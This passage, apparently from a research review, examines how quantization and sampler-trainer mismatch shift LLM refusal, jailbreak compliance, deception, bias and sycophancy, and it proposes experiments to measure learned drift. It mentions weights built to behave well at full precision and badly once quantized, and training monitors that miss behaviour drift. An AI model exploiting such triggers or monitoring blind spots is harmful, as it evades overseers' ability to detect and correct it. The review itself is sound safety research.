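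But individual random draws also moved Llama-3.2-3B by as much as 7 points. Its six draws have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real shift is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average, compared with 2.8 for Qwen. The Llama result could therefore be an unusually large draw from the noise distribution. Kaya acknowledges that six draws give only a rough estimate of that distribution.

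A simple approximation fits most of the table. If gᵢ is the amount by which compliance changes per unit change in weight i, and a is the scale of the error, then for small errors

shift ≈ a · Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ

Reversing the rounding error reverses the shift in safety behaviour, and doubling the error doubles the shift. Random errors cause no shift on average. The pattern is not exact, since up to a third of the shift in Llama did not change sign when the error did.

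The approximation may also explain why 8-bit versions look unchanged. Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error, so an 8-bit error is about a sixteenth as large as a 4-bit one. A sixteenth of 10.3 points is 0.6 points, which is too small to detect with 400 prompts. The ordinary BF16 discrepancy between a sampler and a trainer is presumably smaller still, so these tests could not detect any shift in refusal it might cause in a finished model.

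### Formats, models and languages

The number of bits is a poor predictor of how rounding will change a given model's safety behaviour. In Kaya's tests, AWQ, a popular 4-bit method that uses sample text to choose the rounded values, reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, shifted neither model. MXFP4 hurt the models' general ability to predict text more than any other working format in the comparison, but it did not change Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour, and it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points.

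*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses. The study covers 51 versions of six models, each with up to 7 billion parameters, in several llama.cpp formats, AWQ and GPTQ. It measures text quality with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a response with that of a reference answer. In nine versions, refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points. These included seven of the eleven versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. The table gives some of the nine.

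| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K, about 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A second judge model relabeled 11,470 responses, and none of these versions changed category. The size of the largest losses is still uncertain. Rounding should not raise quality by 8 points. The llama.cpp formats ran in different software from AWQ and GPTQ. If the 16-bit baseline ran in only one of the two, a difference in how the programs prepare prompts could explain part of both the quality gain and the losses. The size also depends on the counting method. By the first judge's labels, the largest change in refusal was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for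 GPTQ.

Kaya ran the original and the AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B in the same software, and compliance with jailbreaks changed by only 1.0 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kadadekar's AWQ version of that model had a refusal rate 22.7 points lower than the original's. The two studies used different prompts and different AWQ software, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but it is evidently too general to say that AWQ weakens refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. Their results are closer for Q4_K_M, which changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.7 points across Kadadekar's six models, although one of the six failed the wider set of safety checks.

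Language also makes a difference. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the percentage of safe responses for two of the models.

| Model | Format | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
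| Llama-3.1-8B | FP8 | 82.3 | 14.6 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16-bit | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FP8 | 86.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |

In the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses barely changed in English but fell by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. The third model, Gemma-7B, became slightly safer in English under both 4-bit methods and less safe in Korean. Some of the decline in safe responses may reflect nonsense rather than harmful answers, because Al Hakim and colleagues put unrelated or garbled replies in a separate category from safe ones.

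They also describe the findings of earlier work as mixed. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that heavy quantization makes models easier to jailbreak but that moderate quantization can make them more resistant. Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models were more resistant to attacks developed on other models but less resistant to direct attacks. In 2025, separate studies by Kharinaev and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues found that quantization can weaken safety. Kharinaev and colleagues also found that small models vary more between quantization methods than large ones do. Most of this work tested only English and a narrow set of methods. If the shift depends on the exact rounding error, as it did for Kaya, we should expect studies to disagree even if none of them contains mistakes.

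*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest contrary result. It tested six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on 313 forbidden requests, and none became noticeably more harmful at 4 bits. Between 16 and 4 bits, the share of requests that got harmful answers was unchanged at 2.2 percent for Gemma-2-9B, and fell from 6.7 to 5.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 20.4 to 18.8 percent for Qwen3-1.7B.

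One of the six, Qwen3-4B, had a rate of 4.8 percent at both 16 and 4 bits. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested the same model on 300 prompts per benchmark and found that a different 4-bit format, INT4, made it comply with more unsafe requests.

| Qwen3-4B, percent | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ, 4-bit | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with unsafe requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
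| Complied with requests to deceive (DeceptionBench) | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Chose true answers (TruthfulQA) | 51.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Followed explicit harmless instructions (InFoBench) | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |

The rise in unsafe compliance is 13 more responses out of 300, which could be due to chance. However, another comparison in the paper, with 426 prompts from the same benchmark and a different judge, showed a rise of 8.2 points. AWQ uses the same number of bits as INT4 but lowered unsafe compliance by 3.7 points.

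On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, rounding to INT4 raised unsafe compliance from 56.7 to 77.6 percent. It also raised the share of highly repetitive responses from 3 to 42 percent. A judge may count a garbled reply as compliance because it contains no refusal, so a large part of the increase in unsafe compliance may come from a loss of the ability to write coherently rather than a loss of safety training.

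Kaya's results for a later release of Qwen3-4B show how easily a small study can overstate an effect. On the first 200 jailbreak prompts, rounding to 4 bits raised compliance by 10 points. On 400 new prompts, the rise was 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Honesty, toxicity and stereotypes

The largest change in Agnihotri and colleagues' Qwen3-4B results is an 11-point rise in deception at INT4. Their benchmark measures how often a model complies with requests to deceive someone, so it is closer to a refusal test than to a test of whether the model lies unprompted. The TruthfulQA score, which measures whether the model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, hardly changed. Rounding seems to have affected this model's compliance with requests to deceive more than its ability to distinguish true answers from false ones.

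Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, found similar stability in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97.2 percent of simple statements correctly at 16 bits, compared with 95.1 percent at 4 bits with AWQ and 96.8 percent at 4 bits with GPTQ. The exceptions included Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on pairs of statements joined by "and", which fell from 91.8 to 73.7 percent with AWQ but rose to 93.4 percent with GPTQ. On free-form TruthfulQA questions, Llama-2-13B answered truthfully 67.8 percent of the time at 16 bits and between 64 and 65 percent with either 4-bit method.

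Fu and colleagues also report that a quantized model often gives false answers when prompted to lie, even though its internal activations still distinguish true statements from false ones. This alone doesn't show an effect of quantization, because an unquantized model can also give false answers when told to lie. Only a difference between the two models would count as an effect.

Rounding sometimes reduces toxic language. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 13 benchmarks at 3 to 8 bits. Quantized models generally wrote less toxic text, and their tone moved slightly from positive toward neutral. They also gave fewer useful answers, so the drop in toxicity may partly reflect weaker or blander writing instead of better values.

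Stereotyping and unfairness tended to increase slightly, again with large differences between models. On questions whose context doesn't settle the answer, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with 4-bit AWQ and to 13.0 with 3-bit AWQ. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 2.2 to 1.6 with 4-bit AWQ and was 2.2 with 3-bit AWQ. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) describes mixed results in the wider fairness literature too, where some studies find that moderate compression preserves a model's biases and others find that it worsens the treatment of underrepresented groups.

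Larger models may need coarser rounding before their behaviour changes. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested how Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B respond to stereotypes in open-ended text. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the rate at which they challenged or declined the stereotype stayed within 5 points of the full-precision originals. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points. The lowest-bit Qwen versions mostly repeated the prompt instead of responding, but a 2.2-bit version of Gemma still wrote coherently and endorsed the stereotype more often. Results from two models can't establish a threshold for large models in general, and the test covered stereotypes, not dangerous requests.

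### How a small error can change a refusal

Many decisions are close, and rounding changes close decisions most easily. Let m be a model's margin for refusing a request, meaning the log-odds of refusing over complying. A model that always takes its most probable option refuses if m is positive. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu and colleagues studied 16 language models and found that the margin after quantization is roughly

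m′ ≈ c · m + b

with c usually below 1. The two constants have different effects. If b is zero, shrinking the margin never changes its sign, so a model that takes its top option makes the same decisions as before. A model that samples is affected anyway. If m falls from 2 to 1.6, the chance of complying rises from 12 to 17 percent. A nonzero b moves all the decisions in one direction. If c is 1 and b is −0.4, every refusal with a margin below 0.4 becomes compliance, and if b is +0.4, the same happens in reverse. A shift in either direction therefore needs no change in the model's general ability.

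*Sirius-Tiamat* reports a case of the second kind in a small model that makes decisions rather than writing text. Rounding to 4 bits left c at 1.01, made b −0.43 and added noise. Again, the decisions that changed were mainly those with small margins. Only 4 percent of the decisions on familiar kinds of input had a margin below 1, compared with 59 percent on public datasets. If refusal works the same way, rounding should change a model's refusals most on requests unlike those in its safety training. That would fit the larger losses in Korean and Arabic, although Al Hakim and colleagues did not measure margins.

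Rounding can also change many close decisions while barely affecting overall accuracy. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) quantized reward models, which score responses during training by predicting which of two responses a person would prefer. One 4-bit version reversed 3.99 percent of its choices, but its accuracy moved by only 0.03 points because nearly as many choices changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The study also points to a separate risk in reinforcement learning, since rounding the reward model changes the rewards.

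A second possible mechanism is that refusal depends on a small part of the model. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. An error that pushed activations along that direction could change refusal while leaving most other abilities intact. Kaya found some support for this in both models whose behavior shifted. Rounding moved their activations along the refusal direction in the expected sense, and the mirror-image error moved them the other way. But in several other versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the activations moved nearly as far without the model becoming more compliant, so the distance moved does not predict which versions will change their behavior.

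Kadadekar's internal measurements are just as inconclusive. The refusal direction hardly rotated in any quantized model, even those that lost most of their refusals. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of models that kept refusing. In Prosvirnin and colleagues' study, 4-bit rounding made words associated with compliance more prominent inside three Qwen models on dangerous prompts, relative to safe ones, but the models' answers did not become more harmful. Such a shift might reduce a safety margin before behavior changes, though nobody has shown that it does.

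Al Hakim and colleagues tried to protect the weights that matter most for refusal. They scored each weight by how sensitive two losses are to it:

score = I_safe − β · I_general

where I is the average squared gradient of the loss, on refusal data for the first term and ordinary text for the second, and β sets the balance. They added a similar score for fairness, kept the top 60 percent of weights in 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The share of safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B in Korean rose to 66.1 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for ordinary AWQ.

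That is also far above the 15.2 percent of the original model, which complicates the explanation. Leaving a weight unrounded can only preserve what it already did, so any gain over the original must come from rounding the other 40 percent. The choice of which weights to round can have a very large effect, but here it seems to have changed the model's behavior more than it protected the model from damage. *Q-realign* (2026) deliberately tunes the quantization step to restore refusals lost in earlier fine-tuning. Other published work shows that weights can also be prepared so that a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

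Outliers, or unusually large values, are a third possible cause. The numbers in a group share one scale, so the largest determines how coarsely the format rounds the rest. Suppose a 4-bit format has seven steps on each side of zero. If the largest value in a group is 1, each step is about 0.14. If it is 10, each step is about 1.4, and every value between -0.7 and 0.7 rounds to zero.

*HiFA4* (2026) reports that when a model carried out attention in 4 bits, the gap between its two most probable tokens narrowed, even on questions it still answered correctly. Suppressing outliers and fixing another error in the calculation widened the gap again. In an extreme case, Al Hakim and colleagues found that an 8-bit method called SmoothQuant made Gemma-7B produce only invalid responses. They suggest that known spikes in the model's activations are the likely cause. Two safety benchmarks counted all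 of these invalid responses as successful attacks.

Rounding causes larger errors on some inputs than on others, whatever the method. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that their errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82. Different methods still shift refusal in different directions, perhaps because the input largely determines how big the error is while the method determines which way it pushes a close decision. Neither this study nor *HiFA4* measured refusal, so the connection to refusal is an inference.

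### From a rounded model to a trained one

All of these studies round a model's weights after training and show how this affects its behaviour. The effect disappears when the original weights are restored. The studies do not show that training with a rounded sampler teaches a model different behaviour. Such a change would be in the trainer's own weights and would remain when the model ran at full precision.

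Kaya's results support one premise of the drift argument by showing that 4-bit rounding can produce an offset related to refusal. The offset may also stay fairly steady during training, as the argument requires, because the error E changes little from one step to the next when updates are too small to change how most weights round.

One weakness is that training on mathematics updates the model on mathematical text, and the shift in refusal depends strongly on context. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 10 points, but the drop vanished when the same prompts came with the first words of a compliant reply. If the effect of rounding changes this much between two versions of one prompt, it may have no consistent relation to the effect on an algebra problem.

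Training can also change refusal for reasons unrelated to rounding. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separates the effect of new training data from the mechanics of fine-tuning, including quantization and LoRA. Safety eventually declined slightly when models trained on their own responses, but much less than when they trained on new data. This suggests that the content of the training data matters more than the arithmetic, at least in ordinary fine-tuning. An experiment on rounded samplers therefore needs a comparison run with the same training but no rounding.

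The mirror-image control could turn the constant-reward experiment into a sharper test. Researchers would first find a model whose refusal rate shifts clearly when they round it to 4 bits. They would then train it by reinforcement learning with three samplers, recomputing E after every update:

1. an exact copy of the trainer, with weights W
2. a copy with the rounding error, W + E
3. a copy with the mirror-image error, W − E

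All three would run at 16 bits in the trainer's own code, so E would be the only difference. Every response would earn the same positive reward. After training, the researchers would measure refusal in the trainer's weights at full precision.

If drift shifts refusal, the runs with W + E and W − E should have refusal rates on opposite sides of the run with W, and the W + E run should shift in the same direction as the finished model did when it was rounded. If both runs with errors refused less than the exact one, a general loss of quality would be the likelier cause. If all three refused at similar rates, rounding would probably matter only for the rounded copy.

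The test would need about 6,400 prompts for a margin of error of 1 point. Kaya's estimates used 400 prompts and had a margin of about 4 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 16 times as many. The test would also need several training runs with each sampler to show how much refusal varies by chance. A follow-up with a mathematics reward could then test whether the effect persists when the model has something to learn.

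## Would a change in learned behaviour be noticed?

A training run that collapses is easy to notice because its reward falls. A run that ends with a good reward but slightly changed behaviour is harder to catch, because the reward doesn't reflect the change. Developers plot other quantities during training, but mostly to detect instability, and some of these fail to detect it.

### Comparing the trainer with itself

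Reinforcement learning software usually plots an estimate of how far each batch of updates has moved the policy. Two common estimates of this KL divergence use the GRPO ratio r, which is a token's current probability divided by its old one:

K₁ = −log r

K₃ = r − 1 − log r

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* plots both KL estimates for the Qwen3-1.7B runs that failed with an ordinary sampler. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, both estimates stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps, close to those of the exactly matched run, although the reward was already falling. The size of the gradient spiked too late to give early warning either. When the sampler supplied the old probabilities instead, both estimates rose noticeably.

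Recomputation hides the problem because both probabilities in the ratio come from the trainer. The comparison also restarts with every batch. In the earlier example with "so" and "thus", the first update lowers the trainer's probability of "so" from 0.60 to 0.595, a divergence of about 0.00005 nats. For the next batch, the change is measured from 0.595. After 100 steps the probability has fallen to 0.20, a divergence of more than 0.3 nats from the start, but no single reading has exceeded 0.0001 nats.

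Comparing the model with the starting model would detect that movement. However, learning also moves a model away from its starting point, so this comparison can't separate drift from learning. Comparing the sampler directly with the trainer, as the admission check does before training, detects the mismatch itself. But the average size of the mismatch is a poor guide to its effect, as Ke and colleagues' runs showed.

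### Separating tokens by advantage

Zhong, Ling and colleagues found the bias with another quantity, which they call the zero-centered loss contribution:

C = −(r − 1) · A

C is what a token adds to the loss, shifted so that it equals zero when r is 1. When the sampler and trainer matched exactly, C was the same whichever one supplied the old probability. With vLLM, C averaged near zero when the sampler supplied the old probability. When the trainer supplied it, the average differed between tokens with positive and negative advantages, and those with negative advantages had the larger upward shift.

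The split matters because an overall average can hide the error. Suppose that switching to the trainer's old probability raises r by 0.03 for every token. C then falls by 0.03 where the advantage is +1 and rises by 0.03 where it is −1. If the batch contains equal numbers of these two kinds of token, the average doesn't change, although every contribution has.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, also use the sign of the advantage, but to work out which updates make the gap itself grow. They add up the squared gaps in a batch:

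D = ½ Σₜ δₜ²

If the sampler stays fixed during one update, then to a first approximation

change in D ≈ η · Σₜ κₜ · δₜ · Aₜ + effects of tokens on one another

where η is the learning rate and κₜ is the squared length of the token's gradient, which is never negative. The sign of δₜ · Aₜ therefore decides whether a token's own update widens or narrows the gap.

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
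|---|---|---|
| Trainer's probability above the sampler's | widens | narrows |
| Trainer's probability below the sampler's | narrows | widens |

If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the sampler gives it 0.4, punishing the token lowers the trainer's probability and widens the gap, while rewarding the token narrows it. This agrees with Marek and Ryabinin's account of drift, because tokens that the sampler draws have, on average, a lower probability in the trainer than in the sampler.

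Assuming a fixed sampler is a weakness when the gap is purely numerical, because the sampler receives the new weights after the update and changes too. In the two-token example, the gap stays near 0.02 whether the reward is positive or negative. A numerical gap can keep growing only if training reaches weights where the two programs round more differently, and the sign rule doesn't show that it will. Li, Zhang and colleagues treat the rule as an indicator of local risk and rely on measurements for the rest.

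They trained two Qwen3 models with both programs running in 4 bits and examined four windows of 25 updates each, ending 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through each run. Their main statistic compares the two widening combinations. It weights each token by the size of its advantage, then divides the share of tokens whose gap and advantage are both negative by the share whose gap and advantage are both positive.

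| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio halfway through | 1.02 | 1.34 |
| Ratio at three quarters | 2.32 | 1.85 |
| Tokens with gaps under 0.05 nats in that period | at least 83.0% | at least 91.9% |
| Lowest twentieth of gaps at the end (nats) | below −42.75 | below −10.94 |

The imbalance grew while most gaps were still small. By the end, the smaller model's trainer assigned almost zero probability to one in twenty of the tokens the sampler had just generated. The order of events is fairly clear, but it is hard to set a threshold for an alarm because, halfway through, the larger model's ratio was already 1.34 while the smaller model's was almost exactly 1.

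The harmful tokens also cluster. Li, Zhang and colleagues divided unsuccessful responses into segments of 64 tokens and looked for strongly negative gaps. These fell from just under 5 percent of tokens in the first window to about 3 percent in the third, but the worst 5 percent of segments held about a quarter of them. The paper describes this as five times what uniform placement would give, which overstates the clustering because the worst segments would hold more than their share even if the tokens fell at random. By a rough calculation, that random share would be 13 or 14 percent, so the clustering is closer to twice chance. The better evidence is that affected segments followed one another 3.8 to 4.0 times as often as expected by chance, up from about 2.6.

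Averaging over whole responses hid nearly all of this mismatch. In the third window, 97.2 percent of the smaller model's responses with an affected segment, and 79.9 percent of the larger model's, still had an average gap within 0.05 nats of zero. Weakening the updates that widen the gap in such segments, and adding a repair term for large gaps that remained, kept training stable.

For alignment, knowing which segments are affected may be more useful than the warning itself, because a developer could read them. If they repeatedly contained sentences in which the model admits doubt or checks its own work, the developer would have reason to test those habits.

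### Tests outside the reward

All of these instruments measure probabilities and gradients, so finding out whether a model has become more sycophantic requires a separate test for sycophancy. No one appears to have trained the same model with and without mismatch and then measured refusal, honesty, sycophancy or reward hacking.

The closest evidence is a table in *AIS* of scores on six general-knowledge and commonsense benchmarks that were not part of the reward. *AIS* trained two Qwen models, mainly on mathematics, with BF16 and FP8 samplers. It also tried its own correction, which adjusts the strength of truncated importance sampling from batch to batch. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, relative to training with a BF16 sampler.

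| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, uncorrected FP8 | Qwen3-8B, corrected | Qwen3.5-9B, uncorrected FP8 | Qwen3.5-9B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.10 | +0.32 | −1.00 | +0.04 |
| PIQA | +0.32 | +1.25 | −1.27 | −0.05 |
| ARC-Easy | +0.26 | +0.21 | −0.70 | +0.43 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.34 | +0.51 | −2.92 | +0.17 |
| HellaSwag | +0.06 | +2.55 | −3.04 | +0.10 |
| WinoGrande | −0.08 | +5.52 | −2.40 | −0.16 |

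Taken at face value, the Qwen3.5-9B columns show that mismatch damaged abilities the reward didn't target, and that a correction restored them. But Qwen3-8B barely changed without the correction, although *AIS* describes a noticeable decline in both models. The largest number in the table is also odd, because a correction meant to imitate BF16 training beat BF16 training by 5.5 points on WinoGrande. Perhaps scores vary by several points between runs for unrelated reasons, in which case the declines of 2 or 3 points could also be chance. It is hard to say, because the table has no error estimates. The benchmarks also don't test conduct, and accuracy is a poor guide to it.

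*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, has a clearer example of a regression that a standard measurement did not detect, though it involves the trainer's precision rather than mismatch. When GRPO updated all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, performance in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, fell by 23.6 points in BF16 and 10.8 points in FP8. A KL measure computed on the model's attention heads was almost the same for both runs, at 0.000222 and 0.000219. Anyone relying on it would have missed both the loss of ability and the 13-point difference between the runs.

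### Measuring why a trait spreads

A behavioral test can show that a trait has changed without showing why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for finding the cause, called trait selection decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address them. Mismatch would be one such pressure if the drift it causes kept favoring the same trait. That the framework could isolate the effect of mismatch is an inference, though the covariance equation that Soubki and colleagues tested suggests how a similar calculation might work.

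With plain gradient steps, the update is the sum of a signal and a drift. If the update is small, ω, the factor by which it multiplies a response's probability, is about 1 + ∇log p · (update), so Cov(ω, trait) splits in the same way:

change in trait ≈ η · Cov(∇log p · signal, trait) + η · Cov(∇log p · drift, trait)

To estimate the second term, the trainer could compute each update twice from the same batch, with and without score centering. The difference is the drift. Researchers would then apply it to a spare copy of the weights and see whether sycophantic responses to a fixed set of questions became more probable. One step would show almost nothing, but summing the estimates over hundreds of steps would show whether the drift keeps the same direction or varies at random, which is the main uncertainty in the case for drift.

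Most optimizers rescale each step according to earlier ones, so signal and drift don't add up exactly. Sampling error also limits how small an effect the method can find. In Soubki and colleagues' sycophancy runs, the summed estimates came within 1.6 percentage points of the measured changes, averaged over three seeds. That is very accurate for a trait that sometimes took over the model entirely, but an error that size could hide an effect of half a point.

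The method can also track traits inside the model. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model over 20 updates, and their estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. To keep the meaning of each feature fixed, they trained only the layers above the one they were measuring. Ordinary training changes every layer, so the direction that represents a trait may rotate.

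Forecasts offer another check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviors will change during reinforcement learning from how common they are beforehand and how much advantage they earn. For a behavior present in a fraction π of rollouts, with average advantage Ā, the push per batch is

push = constant · π · Ā

If responses with and without a behavior score equally well, Ā is zero and the formula predicts no change. A consistent change across many runs would then suggest a cause other than the reward, and mismatch is only one possibility.

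After release there is no reward curve at all, but the covariance identity still has a use. If q is now the served copy's policy and p the trainer's, then

trait rate in trainer − trait rate in served copy = Cov_q(p/q, trait)

where p/q is the ratio for a whole response. A developer could therefore take responses written in service, recompute their probabilities in the trainer, and estimate how often the trainer's copy would have refused the same requests. Reusing the same text removes most of the sampling noise. For answers of 50 tokens and an ordinary BF16 gap of 0.0008 nats per token, this should take roughly a twenty-fifth as many responses as testing each copy separately. It would fail on very long responses, whose ratios vary too much. It would also find only differences caused by the served arithmetic, because both copies share whatever training has taught them.

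### The missing experiment

To find a learned change, researchers have to compare separately trained models, and behaviour can differ greatly between runs with identical settings. In Soubki and colleagues' sycophancy runs, when the suggested answers were right 75 or 90 percent of the time during training, two of the three seeds ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. If the true rate is two thirds, two runs with identical settings will disagree 44 percent of the time. Comparing one matched run with one mismatched run would then show a large apparent effect just as often, even if mismatch did nothing.

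*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a 2-billion-parameter model chose its own rewards while answering questions mostly about itself. All 60 runs started from the same weights, but each ended somewhat differently, with some models claiming feelings and others claiming to be different products. Ordinary training should vary less, because this was a toy project with almost no external standard for the rewards. Even capability results can mislead. In *What Broke & Why*, BF16 had a 6.7-point advantage over a 4-bit format with one seed, but the advantage vanished with four.

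A decisive experiment would start from one chat model and use one mathematics reward, one set of seeds and four samplers:

1. a BF16 sampler that matches the trainer exactly
2. an ordinary BF16 sampler
3. an FP8 sampler without correction
4. an FP8 sampler with truncated importance sampling and score centering

Every sampler would receive new weights after each step, and the trainer would make one update per batch, which would rule out staleness and clipping. Sharing seeds across samplers would keep the problems in the same order but do little to make the later stages of the runs comparable, because the runs diverge as soon as two samplers choose different tokens.

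The researchers would test each model at fixed steps before any collapse, and in each arithmetic: the trainer's, the sampler's and the one intended for service. Let B(s, c) be the refusal rate after training with sampler s and testing in copy c. Then

learned change = B(FP8, trainer) − B(matched, trainer)

rounding effect = B(matched, FP8) − B(matched, trainer)

Suppose the matched model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests in the trainer's arithmetic and 89 percent in FP8, while the model trained with the FP8 sampler refuses 87 percent in the trainer's arithmetic and 88 percent in FP8. In the trainer's arithmetic, the learned change is −3 points. The effect of rounding on the matched model is −1 point. Testing each model only in the format used to generate its rollouts would give 90 and 88 percent, which mixes the learned change with the rounding effect and makes the loss look like 2 points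 instead of 3. The corrected runs would show how much of the 3-point loss a correction recovers.

The number of runs depends on how much refusal varies between seeds. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect, each sampler needs about

n = 16 · σ² / d²

runs for an 80 percent chance of finding it at the usual 5 percent significance level. With σ at 2 points, a 1-point difference takes 64 runs per sampler and a 2-point difference takes 16. Three seeds, a common number in this literature, could reliably reveal only a difference of about 5 points or more. Extra test prompts reduce the error in measuring each model but not the variation between models. The researchers should also choose the main traits beforehand, because ten independent tests at the 5 percent level give a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

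The full design could require more than 200 runs, and Zhong, Ling and colleagues used a machine with eight H100 chips for each of their small GRPO runs. A smaller pilot could use Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic task, where each run had only 100 updates and 12,800 responses, with suggestions that are right 90 percent of the time. A model that follows every suggestion would still earn the reward on 90 percent of the training questions, so this behaviour would be hard to see in the reward curve. Some identical runs already become sycophantic while others don't, so even a weak effect of the mismatch might change how many do.

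About 35 runs per sampler would usually detect a change in that share from two thirds to one third, or the reverse. Numerical error would have little time to accumulate in runs this short, so researchers would probably start with a coarse sampler, perhaps 4-bit, and move toward ordinary BF16 only if they found an effect. If the share stayed the same even with the coarse sampler, they could rule out a large effect on this task, but they would need the longer runs to look for a small one.
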